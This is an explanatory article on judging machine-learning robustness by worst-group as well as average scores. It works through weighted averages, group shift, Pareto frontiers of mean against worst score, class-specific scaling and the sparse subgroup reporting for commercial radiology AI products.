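# Measuring robustness by the worst environment as well as the average

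## Average scores, worst scores and the environments they are taken over

In machine learning, robustness is the extent to which a system still performs well under conditions that differ from those it was trained and tested in. Developers usually report average performance, the share of test cases the system gets right. This average can stay high while the system fails badly on some cases. Suppose a system reads X-rays with 97% accuracy for 95% of patients and 40% accuracy for the remaining 5%. Its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 40% = 94.15%, less than three points below that of a system that is 97% accurate for all patients.

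### The average as a weighted sum

The same sum works for any number of parts. If a test set divides into K parts, then

average = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

where s is the score on a part and w is its weight, meaning its share of the cases. When the score on one part falls by d points, the average falls by w × d points. A part with a weight of 5% can therefore lower the average by five points at most, even if the system goes from always right to always wrong on it, and a part with a weight of 1% can lower it by one point. The sum also limits what a reader can infer from the average. Someone who knows only that the average is 94.15% cannot rule out that the system gets every case in the 5% wrong, because a score of about 99.1% on everyone else would give the same figure.

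Whoever assembles the test set determines the weights, which may differ from the weights in real use. *Coverage, Not Averages* (Klearman, Revutchi and colleagues, 2026) works out the resulting error for search systems that fetch documents for a language model. The expected error of the average is the sum, over all parts, of (weight in the test set − weight in use) × score. If the X-ray test leaves out the difficult 5% of patients, it gives 97%, which is 2.85 points too high. Testing more patients of the same kind only narrows the margin of error around the wrong number.

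Klearman and colleagues found that test questions were spread unevenly across topics in NFCorpus, a widely used collection of about 3,600 medical documents with 323 test questions. They sorted the documents into 326 clusters by topic. Twenty-six of the clusters held 17.3% of the documents but accounted for only 1.1% of the questions. The cluster on immune cells had 122 documents and one question. Search quality was also lower in the clusters with few questions, so the average overstated how well the systems performed. Across three collections, the standard questions left 40–50% of the topic areas untested. These figures do not yield a corrected average, because the number of documents on a topic is not the number of questions that people will ask about it. Klearman and colleagues accept that the true weight of each part of a collection is often unknown, and they advise reporting the score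 on each part, which does not depend on the weights.

According to *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), the standard industry leaderboards for language models rarely break their results down by subset of the test data.

### Environments, groups and regimes

A test set can be divided into environments, groups or regimes. An environment is a setting in which people collect data, such as one hospital, one type of camera, one region or one year. Much of the literature calls this a "domain". A group, or slice, is a subset of test cases that share a stated property, such as patients over 80 or photographs that show a waterbird against a land background. A group can span several environments, since different hospitals treat patients over 80. A regime is a range of conditions within one environment, such as record heat at a weather station or the hours after a sensor fails. A rare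 regime has few examples. A held-out environment is one that contributed no training data.

How a tester divides the data affects what they can find. A system may score evenly across hospitals but very unevenly across age groups. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) describes a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its errors vary markedly between groups of patients defined by age and race together, and splitting by only one of the two can miss this.

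*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a collection of ten datasets, describes two main ways that environments and groups can change between training and use. It treats all the data as a mixture of domains whose proportions differ between training and testing. In domain generalisation, the training and test domains do not overlap, so every test environment is held out. For example, in one of the datasets the task is to find the heads of wheat plants in overhead photographs, and the training images come from five countries and the test images from others. In subpopulation shift, the training data include every group in the test data, and only the proportions change.

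The distinction matters because the failures have different causes. In subpopulation shift, the system has had examples of every group, so if it does badly on one, the likely reasons are that it had few examples of that group or was misled by a pattern that held for the majority. In domain generalisation, it may face something it has had no examples of, such as wheat of another variety or in a different light. Koh and colleagues typically score domain generalisation by the average over the unseen environments and subpopulation shift by the worst group.

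Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, simulated subpopulation shift in isolation by changing only the proportions of the groups between the training and test data. They tested TabPFN, a model pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Two of the four groups each made up 45% of the training data and the other two made up 5% each, while in the test data each group made up 25%. The average of the four group accuracies was about 66% and the lowest was about 31%, so the other three averaged about 78%.

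Real problems often mix the two kinds of shift. Another WILDS dataset asks for estimates of household wealth from satellite images of countries that are absent from the training data, and the score is the lower of two correlations, one for urban areas and one for rural areas. The boundary can also blur, because an environment may appear in the training data but only a handful of times. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, draw it in a different place. They divide subpopulation shift into four types:

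- spurious correlation, where a property predicts the label in training but not in testing;
- attribute imbalance, where some values of a property are scarce in training;
- class imbalance, where some labels are scarce;
- attribute generalisation, where some values of a property are missing from training altogether.

Under the definitions of Koh and colleagues, the last of these would often count as domain generalisation.

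### Why the worst mixture is the worst group

A tester who expects the proportions of known groups to change usually does not know what the new proportions will be. One cautious approach is to find the mixture on which the system would do worst, and a two-line derivation is enough to find it. Let m be the lowest of the group scores, and let q₁, …, q_K be any nonnegative shares that add up to 1.

q₁s₁ + … + q_K s_K ≥ q₁m + … + q_K m = m

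If the lowest-scoring group has a share of 1, the mixture scores exactly m.

A model's accuracy on any mixture of groups is at least as high as its accuracy on its worst group, and the two are equal when the mixture contains only that group. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives the same result for loss, a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Expected loss is linear in the groups' shares, so it reaches its maximum when the mixture consists of a single group. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy that any change in the groups' proportions can produce. The mathematician Abraham Wald introduced worst-case judgment into statistical decision theory. In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), he considered it reasonable to choose the decision with the smallest maximum risk when nobody knows how likely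 the possible states of the world are.

The result holds for scores that are averages over cases, such as accuracy, but it can fail for scores that compare cases with one another. One such score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a system gives a random sick patient a higher risk score than a random healthy one. Suppose that at one hospital the sick patients score 0.9 and the healthy ones 0.7, while at another the sick score 0.5 and the healthy 0.1. Each hospital alone has an area of 100%. When they are pooled in equal parts, the area falls to 75%, lower than at either hospital, because the second hospital's sick patients rank below the first's healthy patients. Precision, the share of a system's alarms that are correct, is a milder case. A mixture's precision is not the average of the group precisions weighted by each group's share of the mixture, but it cannot fall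 below the lowest of them.

The result also covers only mixtures of groups that the tester has measured. A held-out hospital with a new scanner is not a mixture of the measured hospitals, and the score there can be lower than at any of them.

### Scores for the low end

The minimum is the most cautious summary of the low end of the scores, but others are also used. The following invented figures are for two systems, A and B, at twenty hospitals with 10,000 cases in total.

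| Hospitals | Cases at each | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 large hospitals | 800 | 97% | 95% |
| 7 medium hospitals | 200 | 94% | 93% |
| Hospital P | 300 | 80% | 70% |
| Hospital Q | 200 | 70% | 66% |
| Hospital R | 100 | 40% | 60% |

Six ways of summarising these figures give the following results.

| Score | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 95.0% | 93.0% |
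| Equal-weight average over hospitals | 90.9% | 89.9% |
| Minimum | 40.0% | 60.0% |
| 10th percentile of hospitals (second-lowest of twenty) | 70.0% | 66.0% |
| Mean of the three worst hospitals | 63.3% | 65.3% |
| Average over the worst 5% of cases | 68.0% | 66.4% |

System B is ahead on the minimum and on the mean of the three worst hospitals. System A is ahead on the other four scores, including two that people use specifically to assess low-end performance. None of the six scores is wrong, but each leaves out some information about performance.

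The minimum depends only on hospital R, so System B could lose ten points at each of the large hospitals and its minimum would still be 60%. With only 100 cases at R, chance could move that minimum by almost ten points in either direction.

The 10th percentile is steadier, but it doesn't reflect how low the scores below the cut are. System A could misread every X-ray at hospital R and its 10th percentile would still be 70%. Koh and colleagues use this score for a dataset of product reviews, where models predict the number of stars from the text and the parts are the individual reviewers. Standard models reached 71.9% on average and 53.8% for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Because there are many reviewers with few reviews each, the minimum would mostly measure bad luck. But the 10th percentile doesn't show how the worst-served tenth of reviewers fared, except that none of them did better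 than 53.8%.

An equal-weight average stops the large hospitals from dominating, and it ignores how many patients each hospital treats. Koh and colleagues score the wheat photographs this way, averaging over imaging sessions because some sessions produced many more images than others. But one hospital in twenty still has a weight of only 5%, so its score has little effect on the average, as in the X-ray example.

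The mean accuracy of the three worst hospitals is a compromise between the minimum and the average. It does not change if one of them gains as much accuracy as another loses, and the choice of three is arbitrary. It also gives hospital R, with 100 cases, as much weight as hospital P, with 300.

The average over the worst fraction of cases comes from finance, where it is called conditional value at risk. Li and colleagues arrive at it by asking how badly a system could do on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the data. They show that the answer is the average loss over the worst α of the data, ranked by the expected loss for people with the same attributes. In the example, the attribute is the hospital and α is 5%, or 500 cases. For system A, the worst 500 are the 100 cases at R, the 200 at Q and 200 of the 300 at P, so the score is (100 × 40% + 200 × 70% + 200 × 80%) /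 500 = 68%.

Li and colleagues compute the same quantity from a formula that avoids any search over subpopulations:

worst-case loss = the smallest value, over all thresholds η, of η + (1/α) × the average of max(loss − η, 0)

The best threshold is the loss at the edge of the worst fraction α of cases. For system A, that is hospital P's error rate of 20%. Hospital R has 1% of the cases and an error rate 40 points above the threshold, and hospital Q has 2% of the cases and an error rate 10 points above it, so the excess averaged over all cases is 0.6 points. Dividing by α = 0.05 gives 12 points, and adding the threshold gives an error rate of 32%, which matches the accuracy of 68%.

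This score doesn't require anyone to name the vulnerable groups beforehand. However, it dilutes failures in any group smaller than α, which is why system A's 40% at hospital R barely affects it. It also depends on the attributes that define the ranking. If the tester ranks individual cases by whether the system got them right, the worst 5% for system A are 500 of its 504 errors, and the score is zero.

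The choice of α therefore needs a reason. Li and colleagues suggest using the size of the smallest group that the tester wants to protect. In the warfarin data, a tester who wants good predictions for patients aged 50 or over of every race would set α at 5%, the share of the smallest such group. Alternatively, the tester can fix the worst acceptable score and find the smallest α at which the system still meets it. If hospitals require 80% accuracy, the smallest α is about 10.3% of cases for system A and 12% for system B. Each system is at least 80% accurate on any larger subpopulation defined by hospital. System A is slightly better because it meets the requirement on smaller subpopulations.

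Average and worst scores can be taken over measures other than accuracy. Yang and colleagues report the worst group's precision as well as its accuracy. They also report calibration error, which measures whether a system that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time.

### Gap, standard training and retention

The gap is the average score minus the worst score. When the average is taken over all cases, the gap is 55 points for system A and 33 for system B. A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because the gap also shrinks when scores at the best hospitals fall.

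A large gap can also arise because some environments are harder than others. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), a study of predictions for different groups of patients, points out that the best achievable score differs between groups, which makes the worst case hard to define. Koh and colleagues describe the same problem with wheat. Where farmers plant it more densely, the heads are harder to tell apart, so even a model with plenty of local training images would score lower. They therefore compared two models on the same test images. The model trained with some images from the test countries scored 63.3%, and the one trained without them scored 49.6%. Because the test images were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the 13.7-point difference.

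Another remedy is to measure regret, the shortfall from the best score that a model fitted to that environment alone could reach. A hospital at 70% where 75% is possible has a regret of five points. One at 80% where 95% is possible has a regret of fifteen, so by this measure the model serves it worse. However, calculating regret requires estimating the best possible score, and a small hospital may not have enough data for that.

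Most comparisons start from a model trained in the ordinary way, by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which adjusts the model until its average loss over the training data is as low as possible. That average weights each group by its size, so a small group contributes little to it. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They divided the examples into six groups by the correct answer and by whether they contained words such as "never", which are common in contradictions. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 training examples, or 0.7%. The model scored 82.5% on average and 65.7% on its worst group. Other methods, such as Group DRO, minimise the loss of the worst group instead.

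Models produced by these methods often have lower average performance. Retention is how much of the baseline's ordinary performance the more robust model keeps, expressed as a difference or a ratio. With system A as the baseline and system B as the more robust model, retention is −1.9 points as a difference and 98% as a ratio. Although the ratio is close to 100%, B makes 38% more errors than A (696 against 504), with 20 fewer at hospital R and 212 more elsewhere. Whether that trade is fair depends on how bad the errors are and whom they affect, which neither form of retention measures.

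*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) reports average and worst scores from real environments. It studies principal component analysis, which compresses many measurements into a few, and the score is the share of the variation in the data that the compressed version keeps. The data are daily readings from a worldwide network of towers that measure how carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy pass between the land and the air, and the environments are climate regions. The baseline pooled the data from all the training regions. The alternative minimised the largest regret among those regions, with each region's variation scaled to the same total. Over 20 different choices of training regions, the alternative's average score on those regions was lower than the baseline's by a median of 7.5%. Its worst score was higher by a median of 25.6% on the training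 regions and 16.6% on the held-out ones.

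## How to read a plot of mean score against worst score

Each model is one point on the plot, with its mean score on the horizontal axis and its worst score on the vertical axis. Better models lie further to the right and further up.

On the diagonal, the mean and worst scores are equal, which happens only when a model scores the same in every environment. No model can lie above the diagonal, because a weighted average is never lower than the smallest score in it. The vertical distance between a point and the diagonal is the gap between that model's mean and worst scores.

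The mean also limits how far below the diagonal a point can lie. With five equally weighted environments and a mean of 86.8, the worst score is lowest when the other four environments score 100, which gives 5 × 86.8 − 400 = 34. The worst score can therefore be anywhere from 34 to 86.8. With a mean of 96, the range is 80 to 96, and with a mean of 80, it is 0 to 80.

Some plots that look like this one must be read differently. Some researchers plot errors instead of scores. The worst value is then the largest error, so the points lie on or above the diagonal, and better models are towards the bottom left. Others plot accuracy on one source of data against accuracy on another. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this for models trained in one place, such as California, and tested in another, such as Puerto Rico. Its plots include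 the same diagonal, but a model can lie above it because it may do better in the new place than where it was trained.

The vertical axis can also show an average of several worst scores, which is a milder measure than the single worst score. For each attribute used to split the data, Kim and colleagues find the accuracy of the least accurate group, then average these minima. If the worst groups for two attributes scored 80% and 20%, the plot would show 50%. *Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that the minimum tends to fall by chance alone as a tester includes more environments.

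### Five models in five environments

The following invented scores are for five models, unrelated to the two systems in the hospital example. The five environments have equal weight.

| Model | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Env. 3 | Env. 4 | Env. 5 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 60 | 86.8 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 89 | 88 | 87 | 72 | 85.2 | 72 |
| C | 94 | 94 | 93 | 92 | 70 | 88.6 | 70 |
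| D | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71 | 71.0 | 71 |
| E | 95 | 94 | 93 | 72 | 90 | 88.8 | 72 |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on both the mean and the worst score and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model dominates. On the plot, a model is on the frontier if no other model is directly above it, directly to its right, or both above and to its right.

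If we set E aside for now, the frontier consists of B and C. C dominates A, with a mean 1.8 points higher and a worst score 10 points higher, and B dominates D. Neither B nor C dominates the other, because B's worst score is 2 points higher and C's mean is 3.4 points higher. Choosing between them takes a judgment about how much the worst score matters. Someone who gives the worst score a weight of θ and the mean a weight of 1 − θ prefers B when 2θ > 3.4(1 − θ), that is, when θ is above about 63%.

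D lies on the diagonal because its mean and worst scores are equal. This is mostly the result of levelling down, meaning that D scores lower than A in the environments where A does well.

The plot makes the losses from choosing B over A look small, because B's worst score is 12 points higher and its mean is only 1.6 points lower. The table shows that B scores 5 points lower than A in each of environments 1 to 4. The 12-point gain in environment 5 offsets most of those losses in the mean: (12 − 4 × 5) / 5 = −1.6. In environment 1, the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%.

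A fifth model, E, dominates the other four, with the highest mean and a worst score equal to B's, but it scores 20 points below A in environment 4. E fixes the weakness in environment 5 but introduces this new one, and neither coordinate shows where a model is weak. A hospital in environment 4 would be wrong to accept E based on the plot. Even C, which dominates A, scores one point lower than A in environment 1. The plot therefore needs a table of scores for each environment beside it. If there are hundreds of environments, a list of the largest losses relative to the current model would serve instead.

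*Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) addresses a related problem, which is that with more than two groups, several models can share the best possible worst-group error but differ widely on the other groups. It proposes minimising the largest error first, then the second largest among the models that remain, and so on. B and E tie at 72, so the rule picks E, whose second-lowest score is 90 against B's 87. However, the rule does not help the people in environment 4, because it compares scores in order of size, regardless of which environment each belongs to.

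### How the weights move the mean

Changing the weights of the environments moves every point horizontally but not vertically. In the next table, environment 5 has a weight of 5%, 20% or 40%, and the other four share the rest equally.

| Model | Worst | Mean, env. 5 at 5% | Mean, env. 5 at 20% | Mean, env. 5 at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 91.8 | 86.8 | 80.1 |
| B | 72 | 87.7 | 85.2 | 81.9 |
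| C | 70 | 92.1 | 88.6 | 84.0 |
| D | 71 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| E | 72 | 88.6 | 88.8 | 89.1 |

When environment 5 has a weight of 5%, E no longer dominates C, and the frontier consists of the two of them. At 40%, B has a higher mean than A, so B dominates A and its robustness no longer comes with a lower mean. A joins the frontier if the weight drops below 1/41, or about 2.4%, because C's one-point deficit to A in environment 1 then outweighs its ten-point lead in environment 5. Only the rankings of B and E above D hold under any weights, since B and E both score above 71 in every environment.

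Real data can show shifts this large. *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* (2025) includes results for CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the four groups are the combinations of hair colour and gender. A model trained by ERM had an average accuracy of 95.5% over all photographs, 77.7% when the four groups were weighted equally, and 34.5% on its worst group.

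Published averages weight the groups differently. Kim and colleagues give the groups equal weight. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) weights them by their shares of the training data, even if their shares of the test data differ. Points from two papers belong on the same plot only if the weights match. A tester who doesn't know the groups' shares in real use can draw the plot with several plausible sets of weights and see which models stay on the frontier.

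### When a trade-off is forced

Some models are off the frontier because they were not trained well, and a better method would improve both scores. In other cases, the data make it impossible for any model to do well in every environment.

Suppose that the same input, such as a set of entries on a patient's form, has a positive label 90% of the time in environment 1 and 20% of the time in environment 2. A model that receives only this input must predict a positive label with the same probability p in both environments, so its accuracy is 0.1 + 0.8p in environment 1 and 0.8 − 0.6p in environment 2.

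| Share of yes answers | Env. 1 | Env. 2 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 90 | 20 | 55 | 20 |
| Three-quarters | 70 | 35 | 52.5 | 35 |
| Half | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Never | 10 | 80 | 45 | 10 |

The frontier runs from "half" (answering yes half the time) to "always" (always answering yes). Moving toward "always", the worst score falls six points for each point the mean gains, and no training method or amount of data will change this tradeoff. Answering yes less than half the time lowers both scores.

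Only a model limited to this input has to make the trade-off. If the model also received the patient's environment as input, it would answer yes in environment 1 and no in environment 2, and score 90 and 80. An extra measurement that explained the difference would also help.

Liu and colleagues looked for changes of this kind in US census data and traffic records. They split each fall in accuracy into two parts, one from a change in the mix of inputs and one from a change in the label that goes with a given input. In 87% of the 169 pairs of places or periods where accuracy fell by more than eight points, changed labels accounted for over half of the fall. The accuracy of a model that predicts whether someone earns over $50,000 fell 10.3 points from California to Puerto Rico, and changed labels accounted for 89% of that fall.

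Liu and colleagues then built a contrasting case from Californian data alone, with mostly younger people in training and mostly older people in testing. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, about as much as before, and none of the fall came from changed labels. A sufficiently flexible model could in principle be the best possible for both age groups, so the fall is not evidence that a model must trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on the other. They suspect that changed labels are common in tables because tables leave out much that matters, such as local economic conditions. Photographs, by contrast, usually contain what a person needs to label them.

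They also computed regret as a ratio by dividing the transferred model's error by the lowest achievable error on the target data and subtracting one. Errors of 30% and 20%, for example, give a regret of 50%. The ratio was small in five comparisons between demographic groups that researchers often use as tests, such as when a model trained on white men made predictions for non-white women. Raising both the mean and worst scores on such a test does not show that a method can cope with changed labels.

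*Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) includes an income-prediction experiment that shows the other situation, a baseline well short of the frontier. The training data had equal numbers of people at each level of education, and the test data had the original proportions. ERM scored 55% on average and 8% on its worst group. Group DRO scored 70% and 56%, and the paper's own method scored 71% and 61%. Both methods beat ERM on both scores, so ERM's poor worst-group score did not come with a higher average. Part of the gain comes from the weak baseline, since 55% on a yes-or-no question is little better than guessing at random.

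Fitting a separate model to each environment helps show whether there is a trade-off, which a model's position on the plot does not settle. In the form example, the separate models would score 90 and 80, while no single model scores above 50 in both environments. If one shared model scored nearly as well as the separate models in every environment, there would be little or no trade-off.

### Choosing at random between two models

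Choosing at random which of two models handles each case creates an intermediate model without any training. Its point on the plot always lies on or above the straight line that joins the points of the original two.

Let model S score s_k in environment k, let model T score t_k, and let w_k be the weight of the environment. S handles each case with probability p and T handles it otherwise, so the expected score in environment k is p s_k + (1 − p) t_k. The mean is then

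Σ w_k [p s_k + (1 − p) t_k] = p × (mean of S) + (1 − p) × (mean of T)

which is exactly the horizontal position of the point a fraction p of the way along the line from T to S. For the worst score, every s_k is at least the worst score of S and every t_k is at least the worst score of T. So in every environment, including the mixture's worst,

p s_k + (1 − p) t_k ≥ p × (worst of S) + (1 − p) × (worst of T)

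and the right-hand side is the height of the line at that point.

The mixture lands on the line when both models have the same worst environment. A and B are both weakest in environment 5, and choosing between them with equal probability gives a mean of 86 and a worst score of 66, both halfway between the two models' values. When the models are weakest in different environments, the mixture can do much better. Half A and half E scores 95, 94, 93, 82 and 75, and neither model alone reaches that worst score of 75. The mixture with the highest worst score uses A for 36% of cases and E for the rest. Environments 4 and 5 then both score 79.2, and the mean is 88.1. Although E dominates A on the plot, adding this much A to E raises the worst score by more than seven points and lowers the mean by 0.7. Discarding every dominated model would remove this option, which is visible only in the table of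 environments.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) builds this kind of mixing into training. In each round, the algorithm fits a model to a weighted sum of the groups' errors, then raises the weights of the groups with the highest errors. The final model is drawn at random, with equal probability, from the models of all the rounds. Because mixing two models can reach any point on the line between them, the frontier has no dents. The paper also observes that the best worst-group score usually involves a tie between at least two groups, as with environments 4 and 5 above. While only one group is worst, a small shift in its favour still improves the worst-group score.

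One way to trace the frontier is to set a ceiling on the error of every group, find the model with the lowest overall error under that ceiling, and repeat with different ceilings. A study applied this to the records of 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, where the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. The ceiling applied to the false positive rate, the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the model flagged. With no ceiling, the highest rate for any group was about 37%. A ceiling of zero, which a model can meet by never flagging anyone, gave an overall error of 44%, and a ceiling of 5% gave 39%. Seeing the whole curve is useful here because most people would prefer the 5% ceiling to the ceiling of zero.

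Randomising can give two people with identical records different answers, which may be unacceptable in medicine or criminal justice however good the expected scores are. The proof also relies on the scores being averages over cases, as accuracy is.

### One model, a whole curve

Most classifiers give each possible answer a number and choose the answer with the highest. Changing how they choose produces a new set of predictions, so one trained model corresponds to many points on the plot.

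Provost and Fawcett (2000) used this idea to study false alarms in *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*. They plotted the share of positives each model catches against the share of negatives it wrongly flags, which traces a curve as the threshold for raising an alarm moves. They then drew the outer boundary around all the curves together, like a string stretched over them, and showed that a model with no point on this boundary is never the best choice, whatever the costs of errors and the proportions of the classes. Those costs and proportions determine which boundary point is best. If negatives outnumber positives five to one and all errors cost the same, the best point is where the boundary has a slope of 5. If a missed case instead costs 25 times as much as a false alarm, the best point is where the slope is 1/5, which usually means a more sensitive setting.

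Class-specific scaling is the corresponding step for mean and worst scores. The user multiplies the model's number for each answer by a factor chosen for that answer, then picks the answer with the highest result. Suppose a photo classifier gives "blond" 0.3 and "not blond" 0.7. Multiplying the "blond" number by 3 raises it to 0.9, so the prediction changes to "blond". The groups of blond people gain accuracy and the others lose some, but the average falls only a little because a minority of the photographs show blond people. Trying a range of factors traces the curve without retraining the model.

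*Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling* applied this to several training methods on CelebA. Two of them, LfF and JTT, train without group labels and put extra weight on examples that a simpler model gets wrong. Group DRO uses the labels. The figures are averages over three runs.

| Training method | Average | Worst group | Worst group after scaling | Robust coverage |
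|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 95.5 | 34.5 | 82.8 | 83.0 |
| LfF | 92.4 | 55.6 | 78.7 | 74.1 |
| JTT | 89.8 | 75.1 | 82.9 | 77.3 |
| Group DRO | 93.2 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 87.3 |

Before scaling, LfF and JTT seem to trade a lower average for a better worst score. After scaling, ERM matches JTT on the worst group and beats LfF, so much of the two methods' apparent gain came from moving along a trade-off curve between average and worst score that ERM already had. Group DRO keeps its lead after scaling, which suggests that it raised the curve.

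Choosing the scaling factors requires some data with group labels. With 1% of the usual validation set, ERM's worst-group accuracy after scaling still averaged 79.2%, but the standard deviation between runs was 10.3 points.

Such results can be misread because the researchers scaled for each score separately. They list ERM after scaling with a worst-group accuracy of 82.8% and an average accuracy of 95.8%, but these come from two different sets of scaling factors. No single model had both scores, so the pair is not a point on the plot.

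The last column, robust coverage, condenses the curve into one number:

robust coverage = ∫₀¹ max { worst score at scaling s : average score at scaling s ≥ c } dc

For each required average c between 0 and 100%, one finds the scaling with the highest worst score among those that meet the requirement. The coverage is the average of these worst scores over all values of c, counting zero where no scaling meets the requirement. In practice, the calculation uses 1,000 evenly spaced values of c.

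Suppose an invented model has three settings, whose average and worst scores are 95 and 35, 92 and 70, and 88 and 83. If the average score must be at least c, the highest worst score available is 83 for c up to 88%, 70 from there to 92%, 35 from there to 95%, and zero above that. The coverage is the area under this curve, 0.88 × 83 + 0.04 × 70 + 0.03 × 35 = 76.9.

About 73 of the 76.9 points of coverage come from required averages below 88%, most of which no user would consider. The range in which users would choose, 88% to 95%, contributes less than 4 points. Two models could therefore have almost the same coverage but differ greatly in that range. It would make more sense to restrict the integral to the averages a user would accept.

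Coverage also reflects some hindsight. ERM's coverage is 83.0, which is higher than the 82.8% that its chosen scaling achieved on the worst group. An average of worst scores can't exceed the best of them, so other scalings on the curve must have done better than the chosen one. Someone who has to pick a scaling in advance will therefore get a lower worst-group score than the curve suggests.

### Estimating a frontier from limited data

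So far, "frontier" has meant a list of models with known scores. Researchers also use the word for the best that any model of a given type could achieve, which is hard to reach with limited data. For the smaller datasets, including the Florida records, Diana and colleagues plotted their curves on the same data they had used for fitting, so a model in use might not match them.

Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, studied this problem mathematically for linear models that serve two groups, red and blue. They plot the red group's error against the blue group's. They also use a stricter definition of domination than the one above, in which a model dominates another if it has no higher error for either group and no wider gap between the two, and improves on at least one of the three. A model like D, with no gap, can then be dominated only by another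 model with no gap and lower errors, so such a frontier can include models that level down.

The decision-maker picks a weight λ between 0 and 1 and looks for the model that minimises

λ × (red error) + (1 − λ) × (blue error)

If each group's best model has an error on that group no higher than its error on the other group, varying λ from 0 to 1 traces the whole frontier. A decision-maker who knew the full population could reach the chosen point exactly. A model fitted to a sample ends up at a different point, with a weighted error at least as high as the target's.

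When the sample leads to a slightly wrong coefficient, the worst group's error can rise much more than the average error. Suppose the model has a single coefficient β, the red group's error is β², and the blue group's is (β − 2)². With λ = ½, the best choice is β = 1, where both errors are 1. If the sample leads to β = 1.1 instead, the red error is 1.21 and the blue error is 0.81. The average error rises by 1% to 1.01, while the worst group's error rises by 21%.

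In general, missing the target by δ changes each group's error by about 2δ, in opposite directions, but changes the average by only δ². The larger changes cancel in the average because the average is lowest at the target. Fallah and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with any number of inputs. As the sample size n grows, the increase in the weighted total error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, but the shift between the groups shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. On a plot of mean against worst score, a fitted model can therefore land almost exactly at the intended mean but well away from the intended worst score. In large samples, under some simplifying assumptions, each group has a nearly even chance of a lower error than it would have at the target.

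Fallah and colleagues also ran simulations with 15 inputs and 30 examples per group. For each fitted model, they found the nearest point on the true frontier and the λ that would have produced it. This effective λ was higher than the chosen λ when the chosen value was small and lower when it was large, so choosing a λ that strongly emphasized one group gave a more even compromise than intended.

More data help, but the best place to collect them depends on what the decision-maker knows. If the spread of inputs in each group is known, as when a lender has every applicant's details and lacks only the repayment records, it is best to sample more from the group with more weight in the objective, noisier outcomes or more varied inputs. If the spread is unknown and the groups differ a lot in how inputs relate to outcomes, the best plan is closer to sampling equal numbers from each group.

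People often want to see the whole curve before they choose λ. Fallah and colleagues give a bound on the distance between the fitted point and its target that holds, with high probability, for all values of λ at once. For a fixed number of inputs, the bound shrinks roughly as 1/√n_red + 1/√n_blue. With 10,000 red and 100 blue examples, this sum is 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.11. Ten times as many red examples would reduce it to about 0.103, and ten times as many blue examples would reduce it to about 0.042. The bound includes a constant that depends on unknown features of the population, so it can't be used to draw an error band around a particular curve.

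## Radiology products: is there enough data to find the worst group?

A hospital that wants to know an AI product's worst score as well as its average needs results for separate groups of patients, and published studies rarely include them. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviews 545 studies that tested 252 radiology products already on sale. Only 83 studies gave performance by sex, age or race/ethnicity, and six of those didn't give the number of patients in each group. The 77 studies that gave both, 14% of the total, cover 52 products.

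### What the review counted

In November 2024, Walston and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, and the Health AI Register, a list of AI products approved for sale in Europe, for papers published since 2010. Of the 1,546 records they found, they kept those that tested a commercial product on external images from human patients and compared its output with a reference standard. They dropped studies that assumed the product was accurate, such as studies of cost or workflow. One author did the work, which they acknowledge may have biased the selection.

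Most of the researchers had some of the data they needed, since 392 studies gave the number of patients by sex, age or race/ethnicity. Of the 453 studies not limited to one sex, 366 reported how many men and women they tested, but only 59 gave results for each sex. The estimated odds that a study gave results by group rose by a factor of 1.04 per year, but the 95% interval of 0.96 to 1.13 is compatible with no change.

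To show how low a group's unreported sensitivity could be, Walston and colleagues solved the weighted sum for its lowest possible value. Lunit Insight CXR, which reads chest X-rays, flagged an average of 84% of the patients who had the disease (its sensitivity). Women made up 47% of the patients on average, so if every missed patient were a woman, sensitivity for women would be 1 − 0.16/0.47 = 66%. For a group with 14% of the patients, the typical share of Asian patients in the studies that reported race, it could be zero. These are lower limits, not estimates, and they use each group's share of all patients, although average sensitivity depends on its share of patients with the disease.

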